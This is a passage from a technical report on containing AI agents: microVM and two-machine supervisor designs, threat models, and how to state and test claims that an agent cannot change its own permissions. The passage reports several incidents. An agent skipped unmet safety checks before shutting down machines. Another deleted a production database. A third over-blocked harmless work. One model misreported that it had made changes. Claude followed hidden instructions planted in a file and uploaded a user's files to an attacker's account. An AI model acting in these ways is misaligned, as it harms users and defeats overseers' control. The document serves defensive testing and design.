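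Kairos adds little delay. Hempel and colleagues measured about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 per network request. The judging model increased the number of tokens (pieces of text that models process) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. Postponement can also reduce the agent's performance, because the agent may need the result of a request that Kairos is still holding. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, the agent kept 90% of its usual performance when it had to work past one held effect, but only 62% after two or more.

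On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. This result is little evidence of the microVM's strength. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so Hempel and colleagues had to translate each tool call into an event for the monitor. They tested whether the policy and the judging model make good decisions, not whether hostile code can get around the channels.

### Airlock: a second machine for the supervisor

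In 2026, AI agents escaped from several sandboxes. In response, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to contain an agent even if it takes over its own virtual machine and the host computer.

In their threat model, the attacker may control the agent from the start, break out of its sandbox, and take over the kernel of its virtual machine. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be hostile and may cooperate with the agent. The design still relies on the processor, its firmware, and a second virtual machine that contains the supervisor software that applies the user's policy. Both virtual machines are confidential, so the host can't change the memory of either.

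Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate machines, because putting both in one confidential virtual machine would keep the host out but leave the supervisor exposed to the agent. The agent's machine has only two connections for its work, one for files and one for network traffic, and both lead to the supervisor's machine.

When the agent writes a file, its kernel places the request in memory shared with the supervisor's machine. The firmware notifies that machine without involving the host. Software on the supervisor's machine identifies the requested file, rejects any path that leads outside the permitted folder, and checks the policy before writing to disk. Hostile code that has replaced the agent's kernel can send false requests, but these go through the same checks. Network requests take a similar route, and the supervisor adds the real credentials only after a request has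 passed.

Before relying on the arrangement, another computer can request an *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware and firmware about the software each machine started with. This can reveal that someone started a different supervisor, but not that the supervisor is free of flaws or that nobody has broken into it since.

Airlock also sends a record of the agent's file and network activity to a ledger on another system, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An attacker who later takes over the supervisor can write false entries from then on, but can't change earlier ones. New encrypted web connections wait for the ledger to confirm them, but file operations don't, so a few seconds of file activity may be missing.

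The processors that Airlock needs were not for sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype, so they tested its functions in an emulator. They measured its speed on a small Radxa development board, using software in place of the missing hardware. They ran twelve agent tasks six times each.

| Measurement | One virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
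| Part of that time spent on local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Average time with the ledger switched on | not measured | 95.0 s | +4% over Airlock without it |

Local work slowed down by a third, but users would notice a much smaller slowdown because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. Bulk transfers between the machines were affected most, with throughput 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in one virtual machine. The effect on ordinary file access was at most 14%, except for small writes that had to reach the disk immediately, which took about two and a half times as long. The measurements only approximate real hardware, and Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were right.

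The separation leaves some gaps. The hardware protects memory but not the disk, so without further measures someone who controls the disk could put back an old file, as in the replay attack on signed settings. A hostile agent and a hostile host may still exchange information through the timing of their actions. The host can also stop the agent. And the supervisor's machine has a complete Linux kernel, which is much too large for anyone to verify in full.

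A check on a separate computer can also survive an attacker's takeover of the agent's host. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, assumes that an attacker who takes over the host defeats every control that exists only there. His company's system, built for agents that run scientific simulations, makes each simulation process depend on a short lease from coordinators on other machines. If the lease runs out, a supervisor pauses the process. In the company's own test with 16 processes, this added about three seconds at startup and didn't slow the calculation. It also adds a new way to fail, since everything stops if fewer than two coordinators remain.

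### Harm within the limits

None of these barriers can stop an agent from misusing an action they permit. In Anthropic's Cowork, the proxy that controlled the agent's network traffic allowed the address of Anthropic's own servers because the agent had to contact them to work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the traffic through because it was going to an approved address.

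Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. It added a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other. There, it has information the servers lack, but hostile code might reach it by gaining administrator rights in the virtual machine.

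Kairos may have a similar gap. It logs traffic to the model provider but always releases it, on the assumption that the provider doesn't cooperate with the attacker. In the Cowork case, Anthropic didn't cooperate with the attacker, who only needed an account with the company.

An agent can also take a wrong action without an attacker. Microsoft had instructed Azure SRE Agent to shut down certain virtual machines after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent went ahead with the shutdown because its memory included a similar case in which that had been safe. It used a valid credential on a permitted route, so neither the microVM nor the handles would have stopped it.

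In August 2026, Microsoft responded by letting the agent read on its own, requiring a person's approval for every change, and blocking deletions. Its June documentation also lists an autonomous mode in which the agent acts under its own identity without asking for approval. Microsoft hopes to replace blanket approval with a separate guard that checks the operation, its target and the evidence for it, but says this is the least settled part of the design. Metere's system has the same limit. It can prevent a forbidden program from starting, but it can't stop an agent from producing a false result by changing one number in a permitted simulation.

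### A new target and a blind spot

When the check moves outside the agent's process, attackers have a reason to target the code that performs it. Anthropic found that established components such as hypervisors and gVisor had held up, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed. Attackers have been testing the established components for years, but a new proxy may have been tested only by its developers. This is a reason for caution about Airlock, which adds about 12,600 lines of new code, most of it on the trusted side. A flaw in the code that reads the agent's file requests could give hostile code a way into the supervisor.

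Handles and similar schemes can also fail if a website repeats a credential in its reply, which would give the agent the real value, so Tracekit Box removes the value from replies. Secrets can also reach the agent in ordinary data. Azure SRE Agent once found a customer's password in a code repository, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

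Isolation can also hide the agent from the people who are supposed to monitor it. Many companies install security software that looks for suspicious behaviour on employees' computers, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to that software as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that replaces an in-process agent with an isolated one therefore has to decide who will read the new logs, or it may notice an attack later than before.

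### Why keep the check in the process as well?

An in-process check has information that an outside check lacks. When the support agent tries to close a ticket, the checking function has access to the tool's name, the ticket number, and the number of the ticket assigned to the agent. It can refuse if the two numbers differ. The database server receives only a command to update a row, which looks the same whether the agent is closing the right ticket or the wrong one. The loop could send the server the assigned ticket number, but the server's check would then depend on the loop reporting it correctly.

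Hempel and colleagues accept this criticism of their own monitor. A policy written for tools can set a rule for each argument of a call, while Kairos can check only paths, destinations and the values that pass through. They consider the two kinds of check complementary. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls the software around the model a "natural control point" because the agent's actions pass through it. It also recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, which nobody can override by manipulating the text the model reads. A check written in ordinary code meets that standard even inside the agent's process, as long as the attacker has no code running there.

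With an in-process check, the shop also doesn't need a second machine, a proxy or someone to maintain them. It saves little time, since Kairos adds only a millisecond or two. The check can also return a reason for a refusal that the model can use, such as "this ticket belongs to another customer". A blocked connection returns only a failure, and the model may then look for another route.

Such a check will mostly catch mistakes, like the attempts by Hossain and Mahmud's agent to widen its own limits. Running that agent in a virtual machine would have protected the rest of the computer, but the agent could still have changed any setting stored inside the virtual machine.

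If the shop keeps both the checking function and the database limit, it also gets a warning when a deletion gets past the function. The function should block ticket deletions before they reach the database. If the database server ever refuses a deletion from the ticket account, the function has a bug, someone has loosened its rules, or hostile code is bypassing it. The shop can set the server to alert the on-call engineer the first time this happens.

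## How can a claim of write protection be stated and tested?

The claim "The agent cannot change its own permissions" is too vague to test. "The agent" could mean the model, the agent loop, or every program running under the agent's account. "Cannot" could mean that no tool makes the change, that a check blocks it, or that the database server rejects it. "Its own permissions" could cover only WRITE_MODE, or also the rules table and the rights of the database login. A developer who sees a successful attack can therefore pick a reading under which the attack doesn't count.

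A testable claim states five things in advance: the *asset* that must not change, the *attacker's powers*, the *trusted parts* that must work correctly, the *guarantee*, and the *exclusions* (cases the claim doesn't cover).

### Two claims for the support agent

Suppose the support agent has only the ticket tool, logs in to the database with the ticket account, and starts through the launcher that restricts its writes. The shop could then make one claim about hostile customers and another about the poisoned date library.

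| | Hostile customer | Poisoned library |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | WRITE_MODE in the file and in memory, the rules table, the checking function | the settings file, the rules table, the orders |
| Attacker's powers | writes any text the agent reads, as often as they like; has read the source code; gets any tool call the model can write; can crash the agent | runs any code in the agent's process; can use the agent's database login |
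| Trusted parts | the agent's own code and libraries, the process manager, the operating system, the database server, the staff | the launcher, the operating system, the database server, the staff, a process manager that takes no orders from the agent's account |
| Guarantee | no series of tool calls changes the asset | nothing the library does changes the asset |
| Exclusions | wrong changes to tickets; staff who loosen a setting because a ticket told them to | any change to tickets; WRITE_MODE and the checking function in memory; leaked data |

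One forbidden write by the attacker named in either claim would refute that claim. The second claim covers less because its attacker can do more. The first column lists WRITE_MODE in memory as an asset and the second lists it as an exclusion, so a single claim about "the agent" would be either false or very weak.

### What published threat models assume

Four published threat models show how much these choices vary: Agentao, AGATE, the comparison of agent runtimes in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, and *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *AgentSentry*, which is unrelated to Agent-Sentry, describes a defence that reruns an agent's next step with the outside text cleaned up. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the outside text probably caused it.

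| Threat model | What the attacker may control | What it assumes intact | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSentry, by Zhang and colleagues | outside content such as emails, web pages, shared documents and database records | the agent's runtime, system prompt, tool descriptions and authorization code | hostile users, compromised tools, attacks on the operating system or network, a model provider that helps the attacker |
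| *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* | any string the runtime processes, including the operator's prompt; the attacker has also read the source code | the host process, the root of trust for signatures, the audit log's storage, the cryptography | reading data without changing anything, some timing attacks, operators who help the attacker |
| AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues | outside content, or the user's own instructions to the agent | the gate and its stored state, the interception of tool calls, genuine approval events | direct changes to the trusted host mechanisms or the operator's configuration |
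| Agentao, by Jin and colleagues | prompts, documents, tool responses, plugins, tool servers, repositories, other agents | the host application, the enforcement code, the operating system and its file permissions | a fully compromised host, kernel or operating-system account |

These differences make the headline results hard to compare. In AgentSentry's tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, no attack succeeded, but none of the attacks came from the user. Metere, whose runtime is in the second row, warns that the runtime's perfect score doesn't cover the attacks he excluded.

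AGATE is unusual in treating the user as a possible attacker. This makes sense in a company where an operator sets limits for employees. On a personal laptop, the operator and the user are the same person, so the separation between them no longer applies, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The same software can therefore support a claim in one deployment but not in another.

Agentao lists the widest range of attackers, but malicious plugins need to be split into two cases. The enforcement code can still refuse the language model's requests if a plugin supplies only text and tool descriptions. But if the plugin's code runs in the same process as the enforcement code, the attacker is already inside a process that the threat model depends on being intact.

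None of the four covers the poisoned library, unlike Kairos and Airlock, which allow for a hostile agent process but trust machinery outside it.

### When an exclusion is fair

Every claim needs exclusions, since no safeguard survives if all its trusted parts are hostile. The usual argument for an exclusion is that the attacker in question gains nothing from the flaw. Suppose someone reports that the shop's database administrator can loosen the rules by editing the rules table. This is true, but the administrator's job already includes editing that table. What matters is the attacker's gain:

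gain = what the attacker can do with the flaw − what the same attacker could do without it

It is fair to exclude a case in which the attacker gains nothing. The Microsoft programmer Raymond Chen is known for the image of an "airtight hatchway", in which the supposed break-in works only for someone who is already inside.

In a guide to rating flaws, Microsoft says that scenarios requiring an administrator have no security concerns "by definition", although they may still be reliability problems. When someone reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature, and whether it is severe enough for an update. A security boundary is roughly a line that less trusted parties shouldn't be able to cross without permission.

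When an action requires administrator rights, Windows asks a standard user for an administrator's password but asks an administrator only to agree. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* doesn't treat the second prompt as a boundary, so a way around it doesn't count as a vulnerability. This exclusion is fair because Microsoft states it openly and the person at the prompt already has administrator rights. The maker of a coding agent could make the same exclusion for its approval prompts, but it could not then advertise them as write protection.

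The argument that an attack gained nothing fails if it considers the agent's existing powers instead of the attacker's. Suppose the support agent still has the query tool and the shared database account, and a tester shows that a hostile ticket can change the rules table. The agent's login could already update that table, but the attacker is the customer, who previously could only write tickets and can now change the rules.

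Other powers can cause the same mistake. Requiring an edit to the deployment files gives no protection if the agent's job includes deploying software, and requiring a restart gives none if the agent has a tool for restarting services. In both cases the agent holds the excluded power, and prompt injection lets an outsider use it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recounts a practitioner's unverified report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials worked for both. The report doesn't establish why the agent did this. But a write-protection claim that made an exception for "anyone who holds the database credentials" would have remained true even though the company lost its data.

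The developer therefore has to check an exclusion against everything the agent can do, directly or indirectly. Jarmak lists routes that are easy to miss: the agent might assume a more powerful role, edit the policy that defines its role, retrieve a stored administrator token, or ask an unrestricted service to act for it. If the agent has any such route to an excluded power, the developer should remove the route or name another safeguard that covers it.

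The original argument still holds for the poisoned library. The library can already change every table directly through the shared account, so setting WRITE_MODE to "all" gives it no further access to the database. The shop should narrow the login's permissions rather than protect the variable.

### Would the write succeed without the safeguard?

A test should start by confirming that the forbidden write works when nothing blocks it. Otherwise a write that fails because of a misspelt field name can look like a successful defence.

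Before calling any model, Hossain and Mahmud tested whether each of the six protected fields could be changed without the check. Their test program used an unchecked version of the tool to write each field to a scratch copy of the configuration, then read the value back. All six writes worked, but the program could change the list of people who may message the agent only by replacing the whole list of message channels. This is harder for a model to get right, so a low number of attempts on that field is weak evidence of restraint.

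Hossain and Mahmud found a similar problem in their early runs, where the agent was told about only the two configuration tools. When a user asked for a change involving a file tool, the model correctly replied that no such tool was available, so the request gave it nothing to change. They then listed the same system tools as the real product.

The shop can do the equivalent on a copy of its system. It replaces the checking function with one that allows every request, gives the ticket account the right to delete, and tries to delete a ticket through the route the test will use. If the ticket is still there, the test is faulty, and the shop should fix it before switching the safeguards back on.

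### A zero with no attempts

The agent software that Hossain and Mahmud studied comes with a write-gate test that shows a real model six hostile pages. In three runs on two models, none of the six harmful writes was executed.

The gate was never tested, because the number of attempts was also 0 of 6. The result would have looked just as perfect without the gate.

Each test should therefore report two numbers: how often the agent attempted the forbidden write and how often the write took effect.

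| Attempts | Forbidden writes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | the test says nothing about the safeguard |
| some | none | the safeguard, or something else, stopped these attempts |
| some | some | the claim is false, if the attacker had only the stated powers |
| none | some | the write took a route that the attempt counter doesn't watch |

Hossain and Mahmud's tests show that the case in the last row can occur. They used requests that hid a protected field inside a larger block of settings, and an agent without the check could save the whole block without naming the protected path. A counter that looked only for that path would have missed the attempt.

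The study counted attempts from the arguments the tool received and outcomes from the configuration file at the end of the turn. It ignored what the model said it had done. It also excluded runs that failed before the model called any tool, because a crash also produces a count of zero.

In their tests of AgentSentry, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful action takes effect, but they also record whether the agent proposes such an action with no defence in place. This check confirms that the attack text works on that model, but it doesn't replace a count of attempts made while the defence is on.

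If a well-behaved model never attempts the write, the tester can replace the model with a script that sends tool calls directly to the loop. The script can send any call the model could write, because the shop's claim about customers already assumes that an attacker can obtain any such call. Joshi tests most of his software this way, using a stand-in that returns prepared replies. A real model is still needed to find out how often the check will have to block a write.

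### Other wordings, tools and credentials

If the safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, the test requests should use different words from the instruction. Hossain and Mahmud's field-naming prompt would have scored perfectly with the main model if every test request had named the fields.

Testing more than one model also helps. In a small pilot with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet added to the agent's list of permitted senders when a user wanted a colleague to be able to message the agent. The study's main model did this in none of 12 cases. With the check in place, the two Claude models attempted a protected change in 15 of 24 cases and saved none. Each request ran only once per model, so the pilot shows that models differ but does not give reliable rates.

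For a check written in code, the form of the tool call matters more than the wording of the conversation, so the tester should try different capitalization, nested values, and other ways to write the same path. AGATE's tests found a weakness of this kind in its data check, which looks for copied text in a tool call. In one test case, rewriting a parameter got past the check.

Next, the tester should try every other tool that could have the same effect, as Joshi did with the file that stores standing permissions. He recommends a test that goes through the program's list of registered tools and fails if any entry has no expected result, so that no registered tool is forgotten. If someone adds a tool, the test fails until a developer decides what that tool may do. The test can still miss a tool that does more than its entry describes.

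Finally, the test has to be repeated with each attacker's credentials. Jarmak recommends testing in both directions, because a login that can do nothing at all would pass every test of forbidden writes. For the shop, the tests might look like this:

| Acting as | Must fail | Must work |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, through scripted tool calls | changing WRITE_MODE or a rule | adding a note to a ticket |
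| Ticket account, logged in directly | changing a rule or an order, deleting a ticket | changing a ticket's status |
| Report account | any write | reading tickets |
| Rules account | changing an order | changing a rule |
| Code inside the restricted agent process | editing, renaming or replacing the settings file | writing to the temporary folder |

The test in the second row bypasses the agent. If the tester only went through the agent, the checking function would reject the deletion, and the tester wouldn't learn whether the database would have rejected it too.

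Some safeguards stop working when something they depend on is missing. Jarmak built a check to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug. When a program it needed wasn't installed, the check let the changes through. The shop should therefore also test what happens when the rules table is unreachable or WRITE_MODE is missing. It should run these tests on a copy of the system, since a failed test on the real one is an incident. Jarmak also recommends repeating them after any change to a role, a permission or a tool.

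### Is the test itself working?

Joshi calls a test that cannot fail a "blind test". In his own software, the standard test run covered the engine only when it ran directly. Every test in that run passed, so nobody noticed that the tests for the version that communicates with a separate program were failing.

Joshi proposes introducing small mistakes into a throwaway copy of the code and seeing whether any test fails. The shop could delete the line that compares a tool call with the rules table, or make the check accept "ALL" as well as "tickets". If every test still passes, the tests don't check that line.

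The software around the model can also distort a test. During their pilot, Hossain and Mahmud recorded the requests sent by the agent loop and found that, from the second model call in a turn, the user's message came after the tool calls made in response to it. This fault did not appear in the ordinary transcripts. In 23 of 36 replies, Sonnet said that the change had been made before the user asked for it. Haiku did so in 4 of 36, and the main model never mentioned the order. The first call in each case was unaffected, but all the published runs predate the repair, so some counts may change when Hossain and Mahmud repeat the runs.

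The test should include ordinary work as well as attacks, because a safeguard that refuses every action would also record zero successful attacks. AGATE denied at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. A company that published only its blocked attacks would omit denials like these, which might lead employees to switch the safeguard off.

### How much does a zero prove?

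Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation is good for large *n* and too pessimistic for small *n*.

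| Attempts without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 65 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 167 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only 65 of the 167 cases behind the zero for Hossain and Mahmud's check included an attempt, so *n* should be 65, which gives a bound of about 4.6%. Using 167 would make the evidence look more than twice as strong. In the test with six hostile pages, *n* is zero, so the result is compatible with a gate that always fails.

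Even 65 overstates the number of independent attempts, because they came from repeated runs of twelve requests. If they carried only as much information as twelve independent attempts, the exact bound would be 22%. The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

For a safeguard whose decisions vary, such as a trained model or a second model that judges tool calls, this calculation gives the strongest claim that a test with no failures can support. To claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. Jarmak points out that an agent may never accumulate enough observations to rule out a rare and serious failure, and that a record without failures describes only the model, prompts and software that produced it.

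Hossain and Mahmud's check is ordinary code that gives the same answer every time it receives the same field and value, so a 4.6% bound on random failures is the wrong measure of its reliability. The check fails whenever a call takes a form that its code doesn't recognise, or when a write takes a route that bypasses it. Repeating one request a million times would reveal neither problem. The 65 attempts do establish that the software calls the check and that the check recognises the forms these models used.

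The evidence for such a zero is *path coverage*, the share of possible routes to the protected value that someone has examined. Running many tests doesn't guarantee good coverage. Joshi placed a marker at each of the 62 exits from the function that runs a turn. His complete test suite reached all 62, but one group of 65 scenarios reached only 16.

For its claim about customers, the shop would list every argument the ticket tool accepts and everything the tool's code can write. This list is short enough for one person to try each entry once.
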